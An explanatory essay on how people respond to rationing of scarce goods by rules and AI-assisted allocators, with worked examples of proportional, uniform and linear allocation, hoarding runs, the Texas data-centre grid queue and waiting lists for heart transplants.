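# How people respond when AI systems ration scarce goods: evasion, hoarding and gaming

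## Rationing without prices, and three ways people respond

Rationing is the distribution of a scarce good by a rule instead of by price. A government rations petrol when it holds the price below the market level and limits each car to a quota, and a public insurer rations care when it pays only for treatments it has approved in advance. For most of the twentieth century, clerks, doctors and planning offices applied such rules by hand. Software now does part of this work, estimating which households are poor, ranking applicants and checking requests for treatment. Some of it uses machine learning, which derives a formula from past data, where an official would once have written one.

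People responded to rationing rules long before computers applied them. There are long records of how they did so in planned economies, queues and subsidised services.

The claimant is the person or organisation that seeks a share of the good. The allocator is the body that owns the rule and sets its objective, and the operator is the staff, contractor or institution that applies the rule case by case. When petrol is rationed, the government is the allocator, filling stations are the operators and motorists are the claimants.

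### Why some goods carry a rule instead of a price

A price has an advantage over a rule because it allocates a good to the people willing to pay most for it. But public bodies sell many goods below the price at which demand would equal supply, or give them away. *Redistributive Allocation Mechanisms* (Akbarpour, Dworczak and Kominers, 2023) lists examples including some kinds of housing, food and health care, national park permits, and road access. The usual justification is fairness. Most countries gave Covid-19 vaccines away, partly because any charge would have put poorer people at a disadvantage.

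Behind the appeal to fairness lies a point about ability to pay. What a person will pay for a good depends on how much the person needs it and also on how much money the person has, and a price cannot tell the two apart. The economist Martin Weitzman worked out when this matters. Weitzman (1977), in *Is the price system or rationing more effective*, assumed that each person buys

x = A − Bλp + ε

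units at price p. Here ε is the person's need relative to the average, λ is the value to that person of an extra dollar (high for the poor, low for the rich, one on average), and A and B are constants. The ideal share is the average share plus ε, which is what each person would buy if everyone had the same income. Weitzman then measured how far two simple schemes miss that ideal, taking the average of the squared errors. An equal ration for everyone misses by Var(ε), the spread of needs. A market misses by B²p²Var(λ), where p is now the market-clearing price and Var(λ) the spread of incomes. Rationing wins when the second number is larger.

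In an invented example, supply is 5 units per person, and half the people need 6 units while the other half need 4. Half of each group is rich (λ = 0.5) and half is poor (λ = 1.5), and Bp is 4. In the market, the rich buy 8 or 6 units depending on need, and the poor buy 4 or 2, so a poor person with high need gets less than a rich person with low need. The market allocation is off by 2 units for everyone, a loss of 4, while an equal ration of 5 is off by 1 unit, a loss of 1. If incomes are closer together, with λ at 0.9 and 1.1, the market's error falls to 0.4 units and its loss to 0.16, and the price does better than the ration.

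Weitzman left out the money that a market raises, and admitted that its use "might just be the most relevant consideration of all". Akbarpour and colleagues include it. They divide claimants into groups by a label that the allocator can see, such as income below some threshold. They find that the allocator should offer free or cheap rationed supply to the members of a group who are least willing to pay if everyone in the group wants the good and a dollar does more for society in the hands of an average member than in the allocator's budget. Rationing can also be justified when low willingness to pay is itself a sign of hardship, as it tends to be with expensive essentials. Market prices work better in many other settings, such as when the buyers are companies, or when people differ in what they will pay mainly because their tastes differ. Doligalski, Dworczak and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal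 Redistribution via Income Taxation and Market Design*, add that a government with a well-designed income tax should leave goods markets alone if tastes vary only in certain ways.

Akbarpour and colleagues also explain why the allocator has to rely on labels instead of just asking people. If it offered better terms to people who expected a low income in future, everybody would report expecting one. Their model treats the labels as fixed, so nobody can move from one group to another. Much of the trouble with real rationing arises when claimants can change groups.

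Emergencies strengthen the case for rationing by rule. *Distribution through Repeated Market with Buying Rights* (2025) starts from the problem that when supply falls suddenly, prices can jump and powerful buyers can take more than their fair share. Weitzman's formula also favors rationing more as prices rise, because it squares the clearing price, which gives more weight to differences in income but not to differences in need. Several governments rationed fuel in 2026 after conflict in the Middle East disrupted supplies. Emergency rules can outlast their first deadlines. Myanmar's military regime ended its alternate-day driving ban in September after six months but kept the fuel quotas, according to Burma News International's *Myanmar Lifts Even-Odd Driving Rules, Keeps Fuel Quotas* (2026). Sri Lanka kept a similar scheme, which its cabinet spokesperson attributed to continuing uncertainty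 in oil markets, according to Daily FT's *QR fuel distribution to continue* (2026).

The Hungarian economist János Kornai used the term "shortage economy" for an economy in which buyers chronically want more than producers supply at the set prices, which differs from a shortage of one good in a crisis. Kornai (1979), in *Resource-Constrained versus Demand-Constrained Systems*, argued that production bottlenecks limit output in a classical socialist economy, while demand limits it in a market economy. He experienced shortages as a consumer when he tried to build a house in Budapest. Skidelsky, in *Winning a Gamble with Communism*, a review of Kornai's memoirs, quotes the choice Kornai faced over each missing material: keep searching, wait, accept a substitute or give up. Skidelsky thinks Kornai's ideas still apply to parts of market economies such as health care and education. Mihályi (2021),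 in *Professional and ethical dilemmas of economists*, likewise credits Kornai with the insight that every economy has, to some degree, spending limits that turn out to be negotiable.

### The prize

Many claimants respond only in lawful ways, by searching, waiting, substituting or giving up. Others go further, because getting a good below its market price is a gain worth pursuing.

Suppose an allocator charges 20 each for 100 allotments, and many more than 100 people want one at that price. If the price could move, it would settle at 50, where exactly 100 people would still buy. The marginal claimant, who would only just buy at 50, will therefore spend up to 30 worth of cash, time or effort on top of the official price to get an allotment. Across 100 allotments, this gap adds up to a prize of 3,000, which is also what a trader would make by buying the whole stock at the official price and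 reselling it at 50.

Who gains from that sum, if anyone, depends on how claimants try to get it. If they receive the allotments without any effort, the 3,000 is a gift from the allocator to the recipients. If each recipient uses up 30 worth of time to secure an allotment, the gift is lost and nobody else gains. If each pays the 30 as a bribe instead, the operator gets the 3,000.

An allocator can shrink the prize by narrowing the gap between the official price and the clearing price. Raising the official price to 40 cuts the prize to 1,000, and finding more supply lowers the clearing price. But a higher official price shuts out the people for whom the allocator kept it low. An allocator with a fixed supply and poor claimants therefore still has a prize of some size, and has to think about what people will do to win it.

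### Evasion, hoarding and gaming

Evasion is getting the good, or avoiding a charge, outside the rules. Myanmar rations fuel using QR codes, and some drivers lost fuel to people who drew it on duplicate licences. The authorities planned separate codes for the affected vehicles, according to DVB, a Burmese broadcaster. The people using the duplicates took someone else's fuel rather than getting a larger quota by appearing to need more.

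Hoarding is requesting or holding more than one needs at present because future supply is uncertain. A driver who tops up a half-full tank on every permitted day, in case the station is dry next week, is hoarding but may not be breaking any rule. Uncertainty drives hoarding as much as the price gap does, because an allotment that may not be offered next month is worth claiming now, even for someone who has no use for it yet. Kornai saw hoarding on a larger scale in state firms, whose demand became "almost insatiable" because the state covered their losses.

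Gaming means changing what the rule observes without changing the underlying need. Many benefit programmes use a proxy means test, a formula that estimates a household's living standard from visible traits such as the material of its roof. A family that hides its radio before the assessor visits lowers its score without becoming any poorer. Computer scientists study this as strategic classification. *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements* (2026) traces the standard model to Hardt and colleagues (2016). In that model, the allocator first sets a scoring rule, and the people it scores then alter their data at some cost. With the figures above, the marginal claimant gains from gaming whenever the alteration costs less than 30 and is enough to secure an allotment.

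A claimant's score can also change because the claimant's circumstances really have changed. *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (2019) distinguishes gaming from improvement by cause and effect. *Discovering Optimal Scoring Mechanisms in Causal Strategic Prediction* (2023) puts the test briefly, classing a change as gaming if altering the trait has no effect on the outcome that the score predicts. For example, income buys a better roof, but hiding the roof does not reduce income. Taking a job does raise income, so the score should change. The test is hard to apply because an allocator that wants to reward real change has to know which traits cause the outcome and which merely accompany it. The 2019 paper includes a proof that designing such incentives requires solving a causal problem of this kind. The 2026 model lets gaming and improvement occur together without sorting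 the traits in advance, because allocators often lack the knowledge to sort them.

Most of this literature deals with loans, jobs or exams, where a real change is an improvement. Need-based rationing reverses the incentive, so even a rule that nobody can game may reward people for staying poor. A family that sells its motorbike or turns down a few weeks' work to qualify for aid really becomes poorer. This is not gaming under the causal definition, because the family's need has changed along with its record, but the allocator would hardly want it.

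Correcting an error also changes the record without changing the need, so to the operator it looks just like gaming, but it makes the record more accurate. In October 2026 Pakistan's government ordered an audit of fuel stations and the repair of registration errors after 31,000 people had failed to get a petrol subsidy, according to Bhutta's (2026) *31,000 consumers denied petrol subsidy*. The fault was in a register, not a predictive model. If an allocator treats every amended record as an attempt to cheat, such people will go without the good, but if it accepts every amendment, the family with the radio can call its new answers a correction.

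### What AI adds

An allocation system that uses AI can do up to three things that a printed ration card cannot.

An AI system can predict need from data. During the Covid-19 pandemic, the government of Togo wanted to send emergency cash to poor people but had no up-to-date record of who they were. Its programme, Novissi, used a machine-learning model that researchers had trained to predict wealth from survey, satellite and mobile phone data. The model helped to enrol 138,500 recipients, and versions of it have since been used in Malawi, Bangladesh and the Democratic Republic of the Congo, according to J-PAL's *Using machine learning and mobile phone data to improve the speed and cost-effectiveness of social protection*. In *Scalable Targeting of Social Protection*, Aiken, Ashraf and colleagues (2025) compared phone-based targeting with proxy means tests and selection by the local community.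 Proxy means tests were the most accurate, but the phone method gave better value where the budget was small relative to the number of households to screen. They estimate that it would be the best choice for up to 30% of countries' social assistance programmes.

Predicting wealth from phone records also makes gaming harder at first. A family can see that a roof or a radio might count against it, but few people could guess which of their calling habits mark them as well off. For the same reason, mistakes in the model are harder to spot.

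The system can then either rank claimants or approve requests one at a time. In a ranking, claimants compete, so an honest household moves down the list if its neighbours hide their radios to look poorer. When requests are approved individually, gaming strains the budget instead. *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings as Patients Fear Care Cuts* (Hanson, 2026) describes a pilot of this second type in Medicare, the US public insurer for older people. Since January 2026, CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, has had technology companies review requests for more than a dozen procedures in six states. CMS invites the companies to use machine learning but requires a clinician to review every denial.

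Finally, the allocator can revise the rule as new data arrive. Not every system that uses a model does this. Kenya's health-premium model still rested on a 2021 household survey when reporters at Africa Uncensored rebuilt it in *Hiding Behind AI* (2026). Revision also does not require machine learning. Indonesian households complained in 2026 that the government's social database, DTSEN, had put them in the wrong category, and Maharda (2026), in *Getting social assistance targeting right*, argued for using the complaints to refine the system instead of abandoning it. Machine learning changes how quickly the rule can be revised and how many people each revision reaches. Juwita (2026), in *Govt to launch digital aid distribution system in October*, reported that Indonesia was testing a digital aid platform in 42 cities and regencies in June 2026 and planned to extend it to all 541 districts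 and municipalities.

Frequently revising the model causes problems that a fixed formula avoids. If claimants have altered their data, the next version of the model is trained on the altered data. And once people realise that their current behaviour will determine how they are treated later, they have a reason to watch what they do even when no decision is pending.

The energy schemes in Myanmar and Sri Lanka do none of these things. Stations scan a code, but the schemes follow fixed rules and use no machine learning. In Myanmar the quota depends on whether a vehicle's number is odd or even, so drivers cannot raise it by appearing to need more fuel. A driver who wants more than the rule allows can fill up at every chance or find a second licence, which may explain the duplicates found there.

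## Inflated requests and hoarding

Many allocators ask claimants how much they need, although Myanmar's fuel rationing does not. Ministries in planned economies collected orders from factories, warehouses collect orders from shops, and grid operators collect applications from companies that want a connection. Claimants usually know their own needs best, so their requests are useful evidence, but the requests are also easy to change.

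When supply is short, a claimant may game the rule by requesting more than it wants, because it expects the allocator to cut the request. It may also hoard by ordering extra units to keep in reserve, in which case it wants everything it orders. An allocator that sees only the order cannot tell an inflated request from hoarding, and a rule that stops one may not stop the other.

### How stockpiles deepen a shortage

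Kornai's 1979 paper on resource-constrained systems explains hoarding from the position of a manager in a state-owned factory. The plan sets an output target, and production stops when any one input runs out, so the manager worries far more about missing materials than about customers. Deliveries arrive late or short. Offering the supplier more money helps little, because the state fixes the price and other buyers are waiting. It makes sense to order early, order more than the plan requires and keep whatever arrives. The cost of the extra material does little to deter the manager, who expects the state to cover a loss (Kornai's "soft budget constraint").

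Other managers reason in the same way, and the materials they store are unavailable to factories that have run out. Hoarding therefore worsens the shortage that caused it. It also leaves materials unused while other factories lack them, as when one factory has steel but no bolts and another has bolts but no steel. Officials ran this system with plans and order forms, without AI.

In an invented example, three factories need steel every month: the small one needs 20 tonnes, the medium one 40 and the large one 80. The ministry has 140 tonnes, exactly enough, and if orders exceed its stock it shares the steel in proportion to them. One month the large factory hears a rumour of trouble at the mill and orders 120 tonnes, intending to store the extra 40. Orders now total 180 tonnes, so the large factory receives 93.3, the medium one 31.1 and the small one 15.6. The large factory has 13.3 tonnes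 more than it needs that month, and the other two are short by the same amount between them, although the ministry delivered enough for all three.

The small and medium factories will probably order extra next time. If all three factories order 50% more than they need, each receives exactly what it needs, but each sees the ministry cut its order by a third, which wrongly suggests a shortage.

A reserve takes extra supply only while it is growing. Once every factory holds as much as it wants, orders should fall back to what the factories use, and a firm that pays its own bills will stop at a reserve it can afford. The firms Kornai described had less reason to stop, because deliveries stayed uncertain and they were not really spending their own money.

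### Sharing in proportion to requests

Now suppose the mill does break down and the ministry has only 100 tonnes. If the factories order what they need, proportional sharing gives each 71.4% of its order, or 14.3 tonnes for the small factory, 28.6 for the medium one and 57.1 for the large one. This looks fair because every factory takes the same percentage cut.

But a larger order brings a larger share. If the large factory asks for 160 tonnes, total orders rise to 220 and it receives 72.7. The extra 15.6 tonnes come from the other two factories, whose shares fall to 9.1 and 18.2. By asking for 240, the large factory could get its full 80.

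The others can do the same. If all three double their orders, the shares return to 14.3, 28.6 and 57.1 tonnes, and nobody has gained anything. But a factory that orders only what it needs while the others double does badly. The smallest would receive 7.7 tonnes instead of 14.3. No set of orders leaves every factory content to stop, because total need exceeds supply, so at least one factory is always short and can get closer to its need by asking for more.

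Doubling leaves the shares unchanged, but the ministry's records now show demand of 280 tonnes when the need is 140. Officials who believe the figure will build too much capacity, and officials who halve every order to correct for padding will give too little to newcomers who ordered honestly. A machine-learning model that forecasts need from past orders would repeat the error, and its forecasts would look accurate as long as the padding continued.

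Companies have suspected for decades that customers inflate their orders when goods are scarce, but the practice has been hard to measure. In *Ration Gaming and the Bullwhip Effect*, Bray, Yao and colleagues (2019) reviewed earlier cases and found little beyond anecdote. Managers at Hewlett-Packard could not tell whether a surge of orders reflected real demand or resellers trying to get a better allocation. Cisco's chief strategy officer knew that customers were placing multiple orders, but said, "We just didn't know the magnitude."

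### The uniform rule

One remedy is to stop increasing shares once requests pass a certain size. Under the uniform rule, the allocator gives everyone what they ask for up to a common cap, set at the level that just uses up the supply.

To find the cap, the ministry can start by splitting the 100 tonnes equally, which gives each factory 33.3. The small factory wants only 20, which frees 13.3 tonnes. Dividing those equally between the other two brings each to 40, which is the cap.

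Padding no longer helps. If the large factory asks for 160, the small one still takes 20 and the medium one 40, so the large one still receives 40. If the medium factory asks for 80, it still receives 40. The small factory can get more by asking for more, but it already has all the steel it can use and would have to pay for the surplus. A claimant below the cap already gets its whole request, and a claimant at the cap cannot raise the cap by asking for more. Asking for less than it needs can only reduce a claimant's share. A rule is called strategy-proof if no claimant can gain by misreporting, whatever the others do.

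The ministry also gets an accurate record of need. The large factory loses nothing by reporting that it needs 80, even though it receives 40, so the books show a total need of 140 and a shortfall of 40. Somebody planning a new mill would want to know that shortfall.

Serving claimants one at a time until the stock runs out also encourages honest requests. Bray and colleagues credit this result to the operations researchers Gérard Cachon and Martin Lariviere, who called such rules truth-inducing. Each claimant served receives what it asked for, so a padded order only brings it stock it does not want. But the allocation depends on the order of service. If the ministry starts with the small factory and ends with the large one, the small, medium and large factories receive 20, 40 and 40, as under the uniform rule. If it starts with the large factory and then serves the small one, the medium factory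 gets nothing. Claimants therefore compete for an early place rather than over quantities.

### Two ways around the cap

The argument for the uniform rule depends on claimants having no use for more than they need. That fails if steel can be stored or resold. Suppose the small factory asks for 40 tonnes instead of 20. Every factory is now asking for at least an equal share, so the cap falls to 33.3 tonnes and each receives that amount. The small factory has 13.3 tonnes to store or resell, and the medium and large factories have each lost 6.7.

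When supply is uncertain, a surplus is valuable even if it cannot be resold, because a factory can use stored steel if deliveries fall short next month. The uniform rule is therefore weakest in the chronic shortages that Kornai described. It should work better for goods that spoil, or for services such as an operation that a patient can have only once.

The cap also applies to each claimant, so a firm can gain by registering as several. If the large factory registers its two workshops as separate firms asking for 40 tonnes each, the number of claimants rises to four and the cap falls to 26.7 tonnes. The two workshops together receive 53.3 tonnes instead of 40, and the medium factory loses the difference. Registering as three firms would bring the large factory 60 tonnes, and four would bring 66.7. Splitting gains nothing under proportional sharing, since two orders of 40 tonnes receive the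 same total as one order of 80. An allocator that adopts the uniform rule therefore needs a reliable register of claimants. The duplicate licences in Myanmar exploited a fixed quota in a similar way.

A single cap also gives a hospital the same limit as a village clinic. To avoid this, the allocator can base caps on a measure of size that does not depend on the request. If the ministry sets caps in the ratio 1:2:4, matching the number of furnaces in each factory, the shares are 14.3, 28.6 and 57.1. These are the same as under proportional allocation, but the large factory still gets 57.1 if it asks for 160. It also gains nothing by splitting into several firms, because its furnaces are divided among them. However, every factory now has a reason to inflate its furnace count.

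### What honest requests cost

Cachon and Lariviere proved in *Capacity Choice and Allocation* (1999) that no allocation rule that induces truthful orders maximises the total profit of the retailers who share the supply. The steel example shows why. Suppose that a factory's loss grows with the square of its shortfall, so that being 20 tonnes short is four times as bad as being 10 tonnes short. If all three factories order honestly, the ministry does best by making their shortfalls equal, which means cutting every order by the same number of tonnes. Writers on supply chains call this the linear rule.

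| Rule | Small (needs 20) | Medium (needs 40) | Large (needs 80) | Sum of squared shortfalls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear (equal cut) | 6.7 | 26.7 | 66.7 | 533 |
| Proportional | 14.3 | 28.6 | 57.1 | 686 |
| Uniform | 20 | 40 | 40 | 1,600 |

The linear rule is also easy to exploit. If the large factory asks for 100 tonnes instead of 80, orders total 160 tonnes and the ministry cuts each one by 20. The large factory gets its full 80, the medium one gets 20 and the small one gets nothing.

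The same conflict arises whenever an allocator tries to maximise the total and can judge what claimants would lose by going short only from their own requests. It must give more to those who would lose more, so a bigger request has to bring a bigger share, and claimants gain by exaggerating.

The uniform rule does poorly in the table because the losses are squared. If every missing tonne did the same harm, whoever was short of it, every rule that allocated all the steel without giving anyone a surplus would do equally well, and getting honest requests would add no loss. A fair comparison should also use the orders that claimants would really place. Under proportional sharing, the loss is still 686 if everyone doubles their order, because the shares don't change. Padding harms the allocation when it is uneven, because some claimants exaggerate more than others or don't know that they should.

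### A laboratory test

Spiliotopoulou, Donohue and Gürbüz (2022), in *Ordering Behavior and the Impact of Allocation Mechanisms*, tested whether people order honestly when honesty is to their advantage. Volunteers in two Dutch university laboratories acted as retailers ordering from a central warehouse, which shared its stock by the proportional, linear or uniform rule. No AI took part in the allocation. The idea for the study came from a large dairy company in Western Europe that was using proportional sharing.

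In this set-up, all three rules would have served the system as a whole equally well if the warehouse had known each retailer's demand, so any difference between them came from how people ordered. The warehouse also sent out its entire stock even when there was too much, so retailers sometimes had a reason to ask for less than they needed as well as more.

Retailers ordered their true demand 45% of the time under the uniform rule and less than 10% of the time under the other two, according to an account by Gürbüz. Under the uniform rule, they also misstated their demand by less, and the stock went more often to retailers that could sell it. Retailers distorted their orders most under the linear rule, because it requires the most exaggeration to get the same response from the warehouse.

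More than half of the orders under the uniform rule were still untruthful, although no retailer could gain by misreporting. Gürbüz reports that participants distorted their orders whenever they expected a shortage or surplus, whatever the rule. They also reacted strongly to their latest experience, and paid more attention to the gap between what they had just ordered and received than to whether they had received enough. People subject to a strategy-proof rule may not realize that misreporting cannot help them, or may not believe it. An allocator who introduces the uniform rule should explain it, but should still not treat the first orders as an accurate record of need.

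Under the proportional and linear rules, too, retailers who padded their requests believed they were gaining an edge, but their own profits fell. The distortions grew as people learned that others were padding, but once nearly everyone was, efficiency fell little further. This fits the steel example, in which the original shares return when everyone doubles their request.

A single cap may not be practical in many real supply chains, so Spiliotopoulou and colleagues also tried a "tailored uniform" rule, which allows retailers' allotments to differ while still giving them no reason to misreport. Retailers ordered about as honestly as under the plain uniform rule, and the stock was used better where their demands differed.

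These results come from people playing a game for modest stakes, and Gürbüz calls for a study of real retailers over repeated dealings.

### Runs on a warehouse

Bray and colleagues studied real shops and found hoarding under a rule that already made it pointless to inflate orders. They used daily records from 73 very large stores in one of China's largest supermarket chains, all supplied by a single warehouse in Shanghai. The records cover 3,251 combinations of store and product, including detergent and toilet paper, over 1,370 days between April 2011 and the end of 2014.

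Each morning the chain's software recommended an order for every product, using a formula based on recent sales, the season and other variables. The software was not AI, and its formula did not include the warehouse's remaining stock. Staff could see that stock on the same screen, and they changed about 10% of the recommended orders by hand. The warehouse filled orders in the sequence they arrived. It nearly always sent the full quantity or nothing, so nobody gained by asking for twice as much as they wanted.

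A store could gain by ordering early, before the shelves emptied. A simple model in the paper shows how this leads to something much like a bank run. Suppose a product will go out of fashion at some unknown date. Each store expects two more customers for it before then, and losing a sale costs four times as much as being left with an unsold unit. Holding another unit is then worthwhile if the chance of selling it is at least 20%. Under the model's assumptions, that chance is 67% for the first unit, 44% for the second, 30% for the third and just under 20% for the fourth, so each store would ultimately like to hold three.

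While the warehouse is well stocked, a store can keep one unit on the shelf and reorder when it sells. With 73 stores, this arrangement breaks down when the warehouse is down to 146 units, just enough to give every store two more. Any store that waits beyond that point expects to find the warehouse empty, so all the stores order at once and empty it. The chain has the same total stock as before, but the units from the warehouse are now in particular stores. They can no longer be sent wherever the next customer turns up, and every store's expected costs rise.

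The real runs were milder. When the warehouse's stock of a product was in its lowest tenth, the warehouse filled only 36% of orders, against 95% at other times. A store had a 12.8% chance of ordering a product on a day when warehouse stock was that low and a 9.6% chance on other days, an increase the paper puts at 31%. The pattern held in 60 of the 61 stores with enough data to check.

Expected demand could also explain this pattern, because stores that expect brisk sales order more, and those sales drain the warehouse. Bray and colleagues therefore ran 16 versions of the analysis, controlling in various combinations for differences between stores, products and months, for prices, and for sales in the weeks before and after. In every version, stores were between 2.3 and 4.1 percentage points more likely to order when the warehouse was nearly empty. The effect was strongest for the products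 the warehouse rationed most often, and close to zero in some comparisons among the products it rationed least. Two store managers confirmed the habit in interviews. They saw nothing antisocial in it, and thought a buyer who failed to watch the warehouse would be neglecting the job.

Such runs make demand look more erratic than it is. In supply chains, orders generally vary more than sales, which researchers call the bullwhip effect. Here the typical product's orders varied 4.9 times as much as customer demand, mostly because stores order by the case and customers buy one bottle at a time. To isolate the part due to hoarding, Bray and colleagues estimated what it cost stores to run out, hold stock and receive deliveries. They then simulated how the stores would have ordered if they could not see the warehouse's stock. Hoarding raised the bullwhip measures by 6% to 19%, more for orders than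 for shipments.

They suggest a simple remedy: hide the warehouse's stock from the stores. The simulation somewhat overstates the benefit, because it assumes that staff who cannot see the stock go on believing that the warehouse will fill orders at its long-run average rate. Half of the rationing spells in the data lasted five days or more, and a buyer whose orders failed two days in a row would probably realise by the third that stock was short. Secrecy is also harder to justify outside a single company, because patients and households need to plan. If a public allocator hides its reserves, rumours may prompt inflated requests as the stock figure did before.

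### The Texas grid queue

The queue for electricity connections in Texas involves both padding and hoarding. The Electric Reliability Council of Texas, or ERCOT, runs most of the state's grid, and large users such as data centres must apply to connect. Many applicants want the power to run AI, but the queue follows ordinary administrative rules and no AI ranks the requests. In 2023, requests from large users totalled about 48 gigawatts. By 2026 they exceeded 474 gigawatts, according to Reuters' *Texas’ halt on powering data centres reflects U.S. reckoning over ‘ghost’ demand* (2026). That is more than five times the highest demand the Texas grid has ever met.

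Few people think developers will build all of it. Stanciuc (2026), in *Texas has 474GW of data centre requests*, attributes the excess mainly to the queue's incentives and much less to deliberate deception. A developer that wants one data centre can apply at several sites, keep its options open at little cost and build at whichever site works out best. Position in the queue can also decide who connects first, so a company that waits for funding may end up behind a speculative application filed two years earlier. Developers hoard places in the queue much as shoppers hoarded detergent in the supermarket run. Extra applications also resemble the factory that registers its workshops as separate firms, because one claimant appears as several and each request looks reasonable on its own.

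The inflated total does harm even if most of the projects are never built. Grid operators plan power lines and generation years ahead, and Thomas Gleeson, who chairs the Public Utility Commission of Texas, told a conference that without knowing which demand is real "you really don’t know how to build the infrastructure for it." Like the steel ministry with 280 tonnes in its books, the commission has an inflated total, but nobody knows how much to divide it by.

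On 3 August 2026 Texas governor Greg Abbott stopped all new data centre connections until the state had audited the queue. Projects that failed to disclose their owners, finances, water use and effects on the community could lose access to the grid (Patel, *Abbott Orders Full Audit of Texas Data Center Interconnection Queue*, 2026). ERCOT officials expected the audit to cover 250 to 300 projects, most of them data centres, with a combined future demand of 200 gigawatts (ABC13 Houston, *Texas will audit up to 300 projects, mostly data centers*, 2026).

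A freeze applies to real and speculative projects alike. The research firm BloombergNEF warned that it could delay 49.8 gigawatts of data centre demand and cost developers up to $15 billion (Patel, 2026, *Texas Audit Could Delay 49.8 GW of Data Center Load*). The pause was meant to help planning, but officials said it could affect ERCOT's own long-term demand forecast and reliability assessment (Walton, 2026, *ERCOT aims to complete Texas governor's data center audit by December*).

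By early November, 93% of the 465 projects that ERCOT had asked about their effects on local communities had replied. The Gilmer Mirror's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers* (2026) reports that the state's environmental regulator resumed reviewing data centre permits later that month. Governor Abbott, who had halted the reviews in September, lost his bid for re-election on 3 November to Gina Hinojosa, who had promised to keep approvals on hold until the legislature passed new laws. ERCOT is due to report its full findings on 10 December. The high response rate shows that the applicants still want their places, but it is weak evidence that they will build, because answering a questionnaire costs far less than building a data centre and they could have lost their connection by not replying.

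Deposits are a stricter test of an applicant's intentions. Stanciuc reports that when Exelon, a utility outside Texas, tightened its collateral requirements, demand from the high-probability data centre projects in its pipeline fell by 40%. Reuters found that other large utilities had also cut their demand figures after they began requiring upfront payments. Martucci (2026) reports in *Efforts to curb data center speculation gain ground across the US* that similar measures are spreading across the United States, although public hostility to data centres and the way utilities earn their profits complicate them.

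A deposit works in this queue because a developer that applies at five sites and builds at one would forfeit four deposits, while a developer with one real project gets its money back and loses only the interest. The same deposit would do little under proportional sharing. The large steel factory that asks for 160 tonnes accepts all 72.7 that it receives, so it would never forfeit a deposit.

The ministry could instead charge a non-refundable fee for every tonne requested, but no single fee would make both the large and the small factory order honestly. Suppose a tonne is worth 100 more to each factory than its official price. If every factory is ordering honestly, requesting one more tonne brings the large factory an extra 0.31 tonnes, worth 31, and the small one an extra 0.61 tonnes, worth 61. A fee of 31 stops the large factory from padding its order, but the small one still gains by padding.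 A fee of 62 stops the small factory, but the large one would then do best to order only 40 of the 80 tonnes it needs. The ministry can fill all three orders until the large factory's order reaches 40, so each tonne it requests up to that point brings a full tonne. Beyond 40, each extra tonne requested brings less than 0.6 tonnes, worth less than the fee.

The 40% drop in demand at Exelon is also hard to interpret. Some of it must have been duplicate applications, which the collateral was meant to remove. Some applicants may have moved to a utility that did not require collateral, and others may have been developers with sound plans but little cash. A rich company, meanwhile, can post collateral at several sites and keep them all. Weitzman identified the same problem with prices, since what a claimant will put down depends on its money as well as its need. That may matter little when the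 claimants are all data centre companies, but an allocator that asked poor households for a deposit to prove their need would turn away many of the people it was meant to serve.

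## Waiting lists, banked time and the sale of places

People who queue for a good spend time to get it instead of money. Everyone has the same number of hours in a day, so a queue can look fairer than a price or a deposit. The economist Yoram Barzel's *A Theory of Rationing by Waiting* (1974) analyses what people give up by queueing and who ends up with the good.

### How long a queue gets

Take again the 100 allotments that an allocator sells at 20 each when the clearing price is 50. Suppose it serves whoever arrives first, and everyone's time is worth 10 an hour. If the wait were one hour, an allotment would cost 30 in money and time, and more than 100 people would want one. Those who went home without one would come earlier next time. The wait would keep growing until the total cost reached 50, because at that cost only 100 people would want an allotment. The gap of 30 between the selling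 price and the clearing price therefore produces a three-hour wait.

Only a smaller price gap would shorten the wait. Hiring more clerks would not, because claimants are competing to be among the first 100. If the counter worked faster, they would spend the three hours waiting for it to open.

Together the 100 claimants spend 300 hours in line, which uses up the whole prize of 3,000. If the allocator had charged 50 instead, the same people would have got the allotments at the same total cost to themselves, and the allocator would have had 3,000 to spend on supply. Lecture notes from Clemson University (2005) describe a queue as a way of letting people work for a good, but nobody benefits from this work.

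Alderman (1987), in *Allocation of goods through non-price mechanisms*, estimated a model of this kind, in which waiting time brings demand into line with supply much as a flexible price would. Deacon and Sonstelie (1989), in *The Welfare Costs of Rationing by Waiting*, studied petrol under price controls. Drivers who had queued bought more at each visit than they otherwise would, which made sense for each driver but wasted resources overall. Deacon and Sonstelie estimated that this waste and the time spent in line together used up 116% of what the controls had transferred to drivers from sellers.

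Who gets a good through a queue depends partly on how much an hour is worth to each person. A claimant will join only if the wait in hours is no longer than the gain from the good divided by the value of an hour. Take three people with the same income, so that what they would pay reflects their need. The official price is 20. A carer values the good at 80 but has to hire a sitter at 30 an hour, so the carer gains 60 and will wait up to two hours. A second person values the good at 55 and an hour at 10, and will wait up to three and a half hours. A third values it at 40 and an hour at 5, and will wait up to four. If the wait is three hours, the second and third people get the good and the carer does not, despite needing it twice as much as the third person.

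A price of 50 would have served the carer and the second person. When incomes differ, Weitzman's objection to prices applies again. A queue helps some people who have little money but time to spare, but it doesn't help a low-paid worker with two jobs, who has little of either.

### Joining early

People on a waiting list can go about their lives, so waiting no longer takes up their time. The list stops growing only when the delay is so long that the good is not worth having. If each month of delay reduces an allotment's value to the marginal claimant by 5, the wait will grow to six months, when the lost value equals the gap of 30.

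But a claimant who can foresee the need can join six months in advance and lose nothing. As more people do this, the list grows and others have to join earlier still. Britain's National Audit Office reported in *Investigation into car driving test waiting times* (2025) that some learner drivers book a test before their first lesson, expecting to be ready by the test date. The agency that runs the tests regards early booking as a symptom of the long waits, not a cause, but early bookings also fill places that learners who are ready now could use.

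The incentive is stronger when a list gives credit for time already waited. The US system for allocating donor hearts sorts adult patients into six tiers of urgency by a fixed rule that uses no AI. Within a tier, it favours patients who have waited longer. Anagnostides, Zilberstein and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning for Heart Transplant Allocation Policy Optimization Should Account for Incentives*, point out that a transplant centre can gain by listing a patient before there is a medical need, so that the patient banks time. (Centres can also try to move a patient into a higher tier, which is a different kind of gaming.)

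Banked time does the most harm where patients have little time left. In records of US heart candidates from 2010 to 2024, the median time to transplant in the most urgent tier was 26 days and the median time to death was 36 days. These medians describe different patients, so the gap does not mean that a typical patient has ten days to spare. Nearly 14% of deaths came within a week of listing, while a quarter came after more than 118 days. A patient who deteriorates within days cannot bank time, and loses out to a more stable patient in the same tier who joined earlier.

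Anagnostides and colleagues did not measure how often centres list patients early, so the harm from early listing remains an inference from these narrow margins. They recommend scoring patients on a continuous scale and relying less on accrued time. A machine learning model trained on past records could likewise learn to reward an early listing date as if it were a sign of need.

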